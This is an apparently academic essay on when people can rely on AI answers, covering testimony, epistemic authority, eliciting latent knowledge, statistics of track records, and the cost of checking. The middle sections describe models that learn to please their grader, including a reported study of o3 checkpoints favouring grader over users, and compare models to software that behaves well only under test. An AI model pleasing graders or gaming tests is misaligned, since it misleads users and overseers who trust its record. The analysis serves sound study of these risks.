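Lackey's best-known counterexample is a creationist teacher called Stella. She doesn't believe in evolution, but she teaches her class what she has read about it in textbooks, including that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe this and seem to know it, although Stella doesn't know it because she doesn't believe it. If a teacher who accepts evolution taught another class the same sentence from the same book, it would be odd to say that only that class knew it.

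One reply is that Stella merely relays what the textbook's writers know. The principle then needs only a small change, to require that somebody further up the chain knows. This change handles Stella's case but not that of Persia, another of Lackey's characters. Persia's eye doctor wrongly warns her that his drops will make her eyesight unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and tells her friend Fred. Persia had good reason to doubt her eyes, so she arguably didn't know about the badger. Fred never heard the warning and has good reason to believe her, so Lackey concludes that he does know, although nobody further up the chain did. A defender of the principle can answer that Fred was lucky, because Persia would have reported whatever she thought she saw even if the drops had impaired her sight.

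Luck matters in Stella's case too. Her pupils could easily have been taught something false if she only just resists the temptation to teach creationism, but not if her sense of duty is firm. How safely they can rely on her lessons depends on whatever keeps those lessons in line with the textbook, and her private opinion matters only if it might affect what she teaches.

A user may therefore be able to learn from a language model that believes nothing, provided something keeps its answers true as dependably as duty keeps Stella's. The user's willingness to doubt the model also matters. Lackey describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin knows that he is moving to Brooklyn and says so. Quinn believes him, but would have done so despite any amount of evidence that Kevin was joking, and Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin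 is moving. Someone who would accept any answer from a model is in the same position, however reliable the model is.

### Testimony or an instrument reading?

Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that current AI systems have no intentions, so their answers are not testimony in this sense. But it would be strange to treat a paragraph of medical advice like the position of a needle on a gauge. The philosopher Ori Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony" for output that states or implies something, that no human directly helped to produce, and that seems to people like human testimony.

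Bell doubts that the new term "AI-testimony" helps, and gives a case it may not cover. A student has several models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, then picks one of the essays and hands it in. Her professor sees that a machine wrote it, but still learns something from it about the Soviet media. Because a human picked the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony. Bell instead proposes reasoning about a model *as if* it were a human witness, after checking that the differences between them don't affect the question at hand. A layperson choosing between two experts looks at their records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. All of these have counterparts in machines, so the comparison is useful there. Sincerity is one of the human features for which Bell finds no counterpart, so the comparison is least safe when a user wants to know whether a model is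 being sincere.

Some philosophers hold the assurance view, on which telling someone that the ice-cream shop is open means giving him one's word, and this assurance helps justify his belief in addition to any evidence the remark provides. A model presumably cannot give its word, so its answers could never justify belief in that way. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who overhears the remark, and knows just as much about the speaker, seems to have equally good grounds for believing it, though nobody assured her of anything. If so, a hearer doesn't need assurance to have good grounds for belief, though he may want it later if the remark was mistaken and he wants someone to answer for it.

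Inkeri Koskinen has argued that scientists can depend on work they don't understand only by trusting colleagues who do, and that nobody fully understands what a neural network has learned in training. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. Biologists rely on it without having to trust a colleague who understands it, because they could compare its predictions with shapes that laboratories had already measured. People come to rely on instruments in the same way.

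Others compare AI systems with human experts, whose reasoning is also opaque to laypeople. According to the summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Boisseau's *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026) argues against inferring from this opacity that both deserve the same blind trust. Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the comparison was meant to show only that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not that they are experts. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that an AI system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

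Boisseau is right that opacity alone gives no reason to rely on something, since a sealed box of dice is opaque too. Patients have reason to believe a doctor whose reasoning is opaque to them because she has passed examinations, works among colleagues who would notice bad mistakes, and could lose her licence. Majszak and Sartori can accept all this, since they claim only that relying on a machine can be justified. Their suggestion that a machine may belong to both categories suits language models well. A hospital can test a model on cases with known answers, as it would test a new thermometer, and a doctor can also ask the model to explain its answer. But unlike a thermometer's reading, the answer can change with the wording of the question, and the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached it.

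### Can a machine be an authority?

An epistemic authority is someone whose superior position on a subject gives others reason to defer to her. On the usual view, she knows or understands much more than they do. If language models have no beliefs and so no knowledge, as many philosophers think, they cannot be authorities on this view. But Rico Hauswald noticed that people relate to models in much the same way as novices relate to experts, and he proposed changing the definition to include models. For Hauswald, deferring to a model means treating its output as a sign of the truth strong enough to settle what to believe, which is appropriate when its outputs are reliably related to the facts.

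Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age. A definition that counts both the stump and the forester as authorities ignores Craig's distinction. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) avoids this problem by using Christoph Jäger's definition. On this definition, an authority must be in a much better position than the person who defers to it and must be able and prepared to help that person reach the truth, and the person must correctly believe this. A stump doesn't qualify because it isn't prepared to help anyone. Whether a language model is literally prepared to help depends on what its training has made it aim at.

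Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, denies models the status altogether, for two reasons. The first is that they are "bullshit machines", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of bullshit as talk produced without regard for whether it is true. The second is that they cannot take responsibility for their output or be held to account for it.

The first argument is weaker than it seems, because people can rely on a thermometer, which has no regard for the truth either. When a person doesn't care about the truth, nothing else is likely to keep what he says accurate. But training against checked answers might keep a model accurate, and testing can show whether it has. The second argument is stronger if authority involves respect as well as reliance. People do treat experts as answerable for their advice, and a patient harmed by following a model's advice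 can't hold the model answerable. But she may be able to sue the hospital that used it, and an answer's accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone can be blamed for it.

Mizrahi also cites a more favorable view by He and Yang, who adapt Reid's position to machines. They hold that a belief based on a machine's statement is justified if there is no reason for doubt and the machine robustly shows artificial counterparts of truthfulness and caution. The machine, rather than the user, has to meet this requirement, but the user still cannot tell from the answer alone whether it does.

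### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

Once someone has good grounds to regard a person or system as an authority, she has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's judgment should replace it, a view philosophers call preemptionism. The main argument for it is that if the authority is right more often than she is, mixing in her own judgment can only lower her success rate.

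Suppose a program correctly judges whether a scan shows a tumour 95% of the time, a radiologist does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 scans, they will agree on about 770 and disagree on about 230.

| | Scans | Program right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 770 | 760 | 760 |
| They disagree | 230 | 190 | 40 |

If the radiologist always adopts the program's verdict, she is right 950 times. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she is right only about 875 times. Zagzebski's argument is correct so far. But the radiologist's opinion is still informative, because the program's verdict is right 99% of the time when she agrees with it and 83% of the time when she doesn't. If she ignores her own opinion, she can't tell which 230 scans most need another look.

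Lange rejects preemptionism about AI for other reasons. Even an excellent system can miss something that the user knows, and its success may lead people to assume that it has already taken everything into account. A system that also shapes what people read may make its own errors hard to notice. And a doctor who drops her own reasons for an unexplained verdict has nothing left to reason with. Lange therefore proposes that a user should weigh an AI system's output along with her other evidence. In practice she should defer to a recognised authority unless

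- the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The fourth exception would cover a radiologist who knows that the shadow on a scan is a scar from an old operation. Apart from the exceptions, Lange's rule is closer to preemptionism than it sounds. The third exception doesn't apply to the radiologist in the example, because she is much less reliable than the program, and the fourth doesn't apply if she has seen only the same scan. She therefore defers, and the rule makes no use of the difference between 99% and 83%. A rule that weighed all the evidence would have her accept the program's verdict with less confidence.

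Lange thinks the rule will also keep experts in practice, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. It would also require developers to show sustained accuracy and give users some way to spot failures. In 2025 Lange thought few systems came close to meeting these requirements, and that the best candidates were narrow ones such as programs for reading medical images.

### Knowing and telling

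An authority can be highly competent and still mislead. Suppose a mechanic can always tell whether a car needs new brakes. Of the next 100 cars he inspects, 20 do. He tells those 20 owners the truth, but he also tells 30 other owners that they need new brakes, because he wants the work. He is therefore right only 40% of the time when he says a car needs new brakes. He is always right when he says the brakes are fine, so a customer who hears that doesn't need a second opinion.

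Competence and honesty need separate evidence, because a dishonest mechanic's errors differ from those of an honest beginner who gets the same number of cars wrong. The beginner makes mistakes where the work is difficult, while the dishonest mechanic's mistakes all serve his interests, and he will avoid them with any customer who seems able to check. More training would help the beginner, but it might only make the dishonest mechanic better at choosing whom to cheat.

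A language model is competent on a question if it contains the correct answer and can work with it. Honesty concerns whether the model reports that answer or a different one. A competent model can fail to be honest without having bad intentions, simply because its training rewarded something slightly different from the truth.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather. The system and its developers both see measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but nobody has recorded whether the sun was shining, so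 that fact is "latent". The system may be able to infer it, but the developers can't directly reward the system for a correct answer.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the system's own best guess. If the system has observed *o* and someone asks about *Y*, the answer *y* is honest when

P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′,

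where P is the system's own probability. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% success rate, and repeats one of their rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful.

This notion of honesty requires little. A system that assigns probabilities of 40% to rain, 35% to sun and 25% to fog is honest if it says "rain", even though that answer is probably wrong by its own estimate.

For a system with enough information and a good enough picture of its surroundings, honest answers and true answers coincide. Developers might therefore hope to produce honesty by rewarding true answers wherever they can check them. Friedl and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example in which an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a system learns to predict the labels. The system might learn to report whether the code works, or it might become what they call an evaluation simulator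 and report what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, both kinds of system give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They give different answers only later, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, which the honest system reports as faulty and the simulator reports as correct.

The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform perfectly in training over the others, it may produce the simulator instead of an honest system. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, every system that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is a simulator. For instance, if the engineer always passes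 code that fails in leap years, answering "correct" about such code earns the most reward. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because a system can't predict them.

The proofs assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. The companion theorem also requires that an answer affects nothing except the reward. Some of these assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. A real system might have no concept that matches the question, leaving it unclear what an honest answer would be.

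The main result is that this kind of training can't *guarantee* honesty, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. The result gives no probability that a simulator will emerge. The abstract extends the conclusion to all feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour, but the theorem also assumes indifference. Real training methods have tendencies, and may favour one of two systems that behave identically in training, perhaps because it is simpler. That could be the honest system or the simulator, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

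Developers could also try to resolve the ambiguity by looking inside the system, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. Gekhman and colleagues' probe picked out right answers that a model never gave, which is some reason to think that a model's internals hold information about which answers are correct. But they trained their probe on answers they already knew to be right or wrong. On questions that no human can answer, a probe might detect what people would accept rather than what is correct, so the same ambiguity would remain.

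### Models that please their grader

When a model's users and its grader want the same thing, its behaviour in training can't show whether it aims to serve the users or please the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these aims by changing what models believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions did what the grader wanted more than earlier ones did.

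This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please whatever scores it. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how often released models behave this way. Siding with a grader means hiding a known truth only when the grader would reward a false answer, as the engineer would for the leap-year code.

A grader-pleasing model is rewarded for accuracy on questions that its grader can check, so someone deciding whether to rely on it can't distinguish it from an honest model by its past accuracy on those questions. Its errors would fall on the questions that nobody could check, where people are most likely to take a machine's word.

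## What a track record can justify

A hospital asks a language model 300 questions about drug doses, and a pharmacist finds every answer correct. Nobody there can follow the billions of multiplications behind an answer, so the staff have only the results to go on. They want to know what those results justify believing about the next answer.

### Relying on a process nobody can inspect

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every step that matters to its result. Large computer simulations are opaque to everyone, because nobody could go through one line by line as a mathematician can with a proof. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process if it is reliable. Their theory, computational reliabilism, applies Goldman's idea to computers, but also requires someone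 to be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. Norman the clairvoyant doesn't meet this requirement, but he could if somebody checked a few hundred of his hunches against the newspapers.

A history of successes and failures is only one of the reasons they accept. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the other three as verification and validation methods, robustness analysis and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, now sorts the evidence into three broader kinds:

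- **technical performance**, such as high accuracy, few errors and tolerance of changed conditions;
- **scientific practice**, meaning how well the system's designers have built in the relevant concepts, models and theories;
- **social scrutiny**, including clinical trials, attempts to replicate results, and debate among scientists and the public.

Accuracy alone can mislead. Two researchers reported that their software could pick out criminals from photographs of faces with about 95% accuracy. The software contained no account of why people commit crimes, and it succeeded almost entirely by matching facial traits between one set of photographs and another. Durán thinks this accuracy was the wrong basis for calling it reliable. He also mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. That classifier could keep a good record as long as the wolf photographs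 it was given had snow in them.

### One egregious mistake

Humphreys thought that counting right answers leaves out how serious the errors are. A forensic laboratory's face-recognition software might identify the right suspect in thousands of cases and then place an innocent woman at the scene of a murder. That would hardly change its success rate, and Humphreys called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors". He held that if an error is egregious enough, people should stop regarding the software as reliable.

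A serious error may do harm, which affects how high a success rate people should demand. It may also be evidence that the person's other answers are unreliable. If a pharmacist recommends a thousand times the right dose and sees nothing odd about it, she was probably not thinking about quantities. A sensible colleague would then doubt her other answers, including ones that happened to be right. Counting her mistake as one wrong answer in a thousand ignores most of that evidence.

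Durán accepts that the objection is serious, but replies that the right response depends on why the error happened. If a random fault caused it, the users had bad luck and can still regard the system as reliable. They can investigate by running it again under similar conditions, because the same egregious error is very unlikely to recur by chance. If conditions have changed, as when software designed for bare faces misidentifies people in surgical masks, users should suspend their judgment until the masks come off or the developers adapt the software. If their judgment rested on the wrong kind of evidence, as with the criminal-face software, they should look for better evidence and revise that judgment.

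Sometimes nobody thought of the check that was needed. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. In cases like this, Durán relies on doctors and researchers to question the output and, if necessary, overrule it. He thinks a flag as serious as Kathryn's deserves a second look, though having them check every output would defeat the purpose of the program.

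Running the system again is a weak test for a language model because it selects its tokens partly at random. If a model gives a fatal dose in one of every 50 answers to a certain question, a second attempt will be right 98% of the time. The hospital may then blame bad luck, although the fault is a lasting feature of the model. Durán's condition requires a negligible chance of a repeat, and establishing that takes many more than two attempts.

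Durán's other responses require somebody to find out what went wrong. Yet he quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that when deep learning fails, its users can't tell whether to blame the program, the method or a change in the environment. People rely on a track record because they can't see how the system works, and for the same reason they may be unable to explain a serious error. Humphreys seems right that they can't carry on as before until somebody explains it. But Durán is also right that they can suspend judgment without deciding that the system is unreliable.

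One of Durán's examples of a rare error is better described as a misread track record. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket began to break up about 37 seconds after launch and then destroyed itself. Its guidance software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, had to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 16-bit space that can't hold a number above 32,767. Durán treats the failure as statistically insignificant because the software had worked on Ariane 4 and in testing. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and the number would presumably have been too large on every launch. The software's long record of success was on Ariane 4, and applying that record to Ariane 5 is an example of the generality problem.

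### The person reading the screen

Schmidt and Blatt argue that computational reliabilism assesses the wrong process. A computer's output justifies nothing until somebody forms a belief from it, so the process to assess includes that person. Their example is KIARA, a research project that develops rescue robots for emergencies such as dirty bombs. When the robot's camera software displays "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while an operator who knows the software's limits will be more cautious. The same display can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

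The robot also maps radiation. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it can mislead in a contaminated laboratory, and gamma rays may mask alpha or beta rays. A police officer who doesn't know these limits can form a false belief from a map that works as intended. By the same reasoning, the hospital should test both the model alone and its nurses when they use the model.

Schmidt and Blatt also hold that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when the stakes are higher. They borrow a well-known example in which a man drives past his bank on a Friday, sees a long queue and decides to come back the next day, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. If being wrong would mean a small fine, many people will say he knows the bank will be open. If it would mean disaster, they will say he needs to check. Some philosophers think the stakes affect only what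 he should do, not what he knows. The hospital doesn't have to settle this dispute. Its 300 right answers are equally good evidence about the error rate whatever the stakes, and whether that rate is low enough depends on how bad an error would be.

Most users can't gather this evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifying institutions to do it, working to recognised standards under public scrutiny. Developers would have to give the certifiers what the paper calls a construction model, which describes the system's main parts, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This requirement makes the theory somewhat less appealing than it originally was, because a certifier needs some idea of how a system works to know where its errors are likely to be.

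### How much 300 right answers show

Statistics gives the hospital a precise answer, on the assumption that its questions were independent of each other and representative of the ones its staff will ask. If the model's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it gets *n* questions right in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

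(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e*, so

*e* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model answers 300 questions without a mistake, the bound on its error rate is 3/300, or 1%. A model with a 1% error rate would do this only about one time in twenty. The probability that the error rate is below 1% also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe beforehand, but someone who began by considering every error rate equally likely would put it at about 95%.

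The table gives the approximate number of trials needed to support various claims, depending on how many errors turn up.

| Error rate below | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

At a minute per answer, the pharmacist would need 500 hours to check 30,000 answers, and a single mistake near the end would mean checking another 17,000. Ordinary testing is therefore bad at ruling out the errors that worried Humphreys. If a model gives a fatal answer once in 10,000 questions, a test of 300 questions will miss the problem 97% of the time.

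### A hundred steps in a row

Even a 1% error rate per step can make failure likely in a task with many steps, because one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of 100 successes in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96–98% accuracy on single questions can fail at most multi-step tasks for this reason. If failures are again independent, failure becomes more likely than success after 17 steps at 96% accuracy and after 35 steps at 98%.

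To have a 95% chance of completing all 100 steps, a system needs to succeed at each one about 99.95% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that per-step rate would take nearly 6,000 trials without a failure.

Failures are often not independent, though. The model might fail at 1% of steps because one document in a hundred is in a format it can't read, and it gets every step wrong on that document. It would then complete 99% of its tasks. A 99% success rate per step can mean finishing about a third of the tasks or nearly all of them, so finding out how often a system completes whole tasks requires testing it on whole tasks. Those tests also count the tasks it completes by noticing a bad step and correcting it.

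### When the record stops applying

The pharmacist probably wrote her 300 questions about common drugs for adults and spelt the names correctly, but a nurse on the night shift may ask about a premature baby and misspell the drug. Drawing the test questions at random from those that staff really ask is much better, but it can still miss rare kinds of question. If one question in 1,000 concerns premature babies, a random 300 will include none of them about three times in four. The model could get every question about premature babies wrong and still have an overall error rate well under 1%. The hospital's claim about the average would be true, but it wouldn't justify relying on an answer about a premature baby.

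High scores on standard tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of model capabilities.

If the pharmacist took her questions from a published quiz, the model may have seen the answers in training, and its perfect score might show only that it remembered them. Test-makers can write new questions and keep them secret, but a company that runs its own model on a secret test may see the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to make benchmarks of proprietary models more trustworthy by running them in cryptographically secure environments.

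The developer may also replace the model. The new version is usually better on average, but it can be worse at something the old one did well, and the 300 right answers came from the old one. If a hospital needs an error rate below 1 in 10,000 and its supplier updates the model every month, the hospital would have to repeat its 500 hours of checking every month or find other evidence that the update changed nothing important.

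Copies of a model also share its mistakes. If 1,000 hospitals each ask their own pharmacist for the dose of the same new drug, and each pharmacist independently has a 1% chance of error, about ten hospitals will get it wrong. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, and that answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 99% chance that no hospital gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of errors is the same, but the shared mistake is harder to notice because no hospital has a different answer to compare it with. Because copies share mistakes, asking 300 of them the same question is much closer to one trial than to 300.

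Finally, a system may behave well only during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. More tests of the same kind would have produced more clean results. A language model that has learned to satisfy whatever scores it, as the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied increasingly did, could have the same defect without anyone designing it in. A hospital can protect itself to some extent by checking a random sample of the answers its staff receive, provided that nothing in the questions reveals which answers will be checked.

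All of this applies to human experts to some degree. A heart specialist may be a poor judge of a rash. Students pass exams by learning past papers, and drivers are more careful with an examiner in the car. Doctors who trained from the same textbook can share its errors. But people change more slowly than software, and no doctor works in 1,000 hospitals at once, so sudden changes and shared mistakes are mainly problems with machines.

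Human records are also often shorter. If a surgeon has done 40 operations of one kind without a serious complication, her record supports only the claim that her rate of serious complications is under 7.5%. But patients can also consider her qualifications, her colleagues' scrutiny, and the records of other surgeons with the same training. Durán wants this kind of further evidence for computers. Most people also have a fair idea of which human abilities go together. For example, someone who can repair a heart valve can be relied on to count the swabs. It is less safe to assume that a machine's abilities go together in the same way.

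### Easy questions, sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that solve very hard problems can also get easy ones right every time. Google DeepMind released the exam on 24 November 2026. It has 544 short questions, 316 of which include an image, in 136 families made up of an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The company keeps 432 of the questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

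According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The model can't search the web or run code. The table shows results for four of the 18 models.

| Model | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
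| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest model | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96–98% of questions right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. They had the ability, since all five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough for credit. The difference between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

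Astra's errors were also far from independent. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt, and it gave 16 right answers in a row for 92.4% of families. If its mistakes had fallen at random, that second figure would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶), so the errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families. Someone whose questions resemble those families will meet errors again and again. Other users can expect longer runs of right answers than they would if errors were random.

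Misperceiving an image caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in another 23%. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. Fable, which leads the AA-Omniscience test of expert knowledge, came well behind Astra here, but that may reflect its image perception more than its consistency.

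Models would presumably make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions than these figures show, because every original question in the test had already caused a failure. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four attempts and a failure would look absurd. Astra's score is also uncertain by four or five points either way, because the test has only 136 families.

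The models compare better with humans than the exam's name suggests. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered every original question correctly, but their average on a single attempt was 90.8%, lower than Astra's. People also lose count and misread signs. To test whether they are more consistent than the best models, they would have to answer each question 16 times too.

### The same question every day

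Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been testing consistency over weeks instead of over repeated attempts. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its first report, published in 2026, fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They analysed the answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to disputed matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on five criteria:

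- factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly;
- transparency about sources and uncertainty;
- timeliness, or whether the information is current;
- consistency, meaning materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings;
- civic responsibility, which covers balance and avoiding the spread of misinformation.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. They varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. In a few cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

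A person who asks once can't see this kind of variation. If a chatbot gives the wrong figure on Sunday and the right one on Monday, Sunday's user has no reason to suspect anything, and a tester who only checks on Monday would record a success. Random token selection, different search results or an unannounced update could cause such a change. Spreading a test over ten weeks catches all of these, but it can't make up for a small number of questions. Although asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot, they are still answers to 22 questions, so applying the 3/*n* rule with *n* = 1,540 would give a badly wrong result.

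A consistent answer can also be wrong. On questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several of the chatbots answered as if one part's rules applied everywhere. If the answer gave England's rule, someone in London could check it every day for ten weeks and find it right each time, but it would still be wrong for someone in Glasgow.

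## When checking is worth its cost

An importer asks a language model which customs code applies to a shipment of bicycle lamps. A wrong code will bring a $1,000 fine, and a customs broker charges $15 to check the code. The model's record on similar goods shows roughly how often its codes are right, but she still has to decide whether that is often enough to skip the broker.

### A rule for a single answer

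In the simplest case, the decision depends on four numbers: the probability *p* that the answer is right, the loss *L* from an error that nobody catches, the cost *c* of a check, and the share *d* of errors that the check catches. Without a check, her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With one, she pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so her expected cost is *c* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L*. Checking is cheaper when

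*d*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*,

which means when *p* is below 1 − *c*/(*dL*). If the broker catches every error, the threshold is 1 − 15/1,000, or 98.5%. If he catches only half of them, it falls to 97%.

| Chance that the code is right | Average saving if the check catches every error | Average saving if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 | $50 |
| 97% | $30 | $15 |
| 98.5% | $15 | $7.50 |
| 99.5% | $5 | $2.50 |

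At 98%, she should pay $15 for the better check, which saves $20 on average, but not for the worse one, which saves $10. A worse check is a reason to check less often, because it saves her less for the same money.

The rule assumes that correcting an error is free once the broker has found it, and that he never rejects a right code. If a correction costs *r*, and he wrongly rejects a share *f* of the right codes at a cost of *k* each, the condition becomes

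*d*(1 − *p*)(*L* − *r*) > *c* + *pfk*.

False alarms matter most when the model is nearly always right. If *p* is 98.5% and the broker catches every error but also rejects 2% of the correct codes, more than half of the codes he rejects will be correct.

The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful, so it overrates a check that catches nine errors in ten but misses the expensive ones. It holds only if the importer will act on the result. If she has to file the same form tonight whatever the broker says, asking him doesn't help her.

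The engineer C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind for machines that read printed characters, first in a 1957 paper and then more generally in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Such a machine can either name a character or reject it and leave it for someone else to read. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises Chow's rule as rejecting whenever the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of rejecting. The importer's rule is the same when *d* = 1.

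Applying Chow's rule doesn't require a precise probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection is penalized a fifth as much as an error. The machine should then accept its best guess whenever that guess is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the figure is 88% or 96%. Similarly, the importer only needs to know whether her probability is above or below 98.5%.

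### Losses that cannot be undone

If the customs office lets importers correct a code free of charge within 30 days, an importer's *L* is small, and she can file now and check later, or wait to see whether anyone complains. If an error can't be undone, *L* includes everything that follows from it, and she has to check before she acts.

Minimising the average loss may also be the wrong goal. Suppose she has $100,000 in savings and faces a 1% chance of a mistake that would cost her $90,000. Her average loss is $900, so under the rule she shouldn't pay $1,200 for a perfect check. But most people would reasonably pay, because losing nearly everything hurts more than 75 times as much as losing $1,200. If every halving of her savings would hurt her equally, the check is worth about $2,300 to her.

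Judging by the average loss makes sense when losses are small, because gains elsewhere can make up for them, but nothing makes up for a loss that ends a business or a life. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a loss, the chance of at least one such loss in 10,000 answers is about 63%. A hospital's checking policy implies a price for a patient's death, even though the hospital may refuse to set one. If it pays $15 to check each answer that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, it spends $1.5 million for each death it prevents.

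### When *p* is itself a guess

Suppose the importer thinks it equally likely that the model is right about goods like hers 99.9% of the time or 90% of the time. For a single shipment, only the average chance of an error matters. That is 5.05%, so the expected loss is $50.50, and she shouldn't pay a broker who charges $60.

If she has 1,000 shipments to come, she should pay him to check the first 50. This costs about $475 more than it saves on those shipments, but she will probably learn which model she has. The worse one would make about five mistakes in 50, and the better one would usually make none. If she has the worse one, having the other 950 checked saves $38,000. Early checks are therefore worth more than the rule for a single answer implies, because they also help her decide whether to keep checking.

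Errors in *p* can also differ between kinds of question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Similarly, a hospital could set a stricter threshold for premature babies than for adults if it suspected that the model's confidence was too high for babies.

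### Cheap checks and good ones

The importer could also ask the model how sure it is, which costs almost nothing but is less reliable than asking the broker. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out how to combine two such checks. Weak verification gives each response a score between 0 and 1. Strong verification, which might be a careful reading by an expert, takes more resources, and they treat its verdict as final. After seeing the score, a system can accept the response, reject it, or use strong verification.

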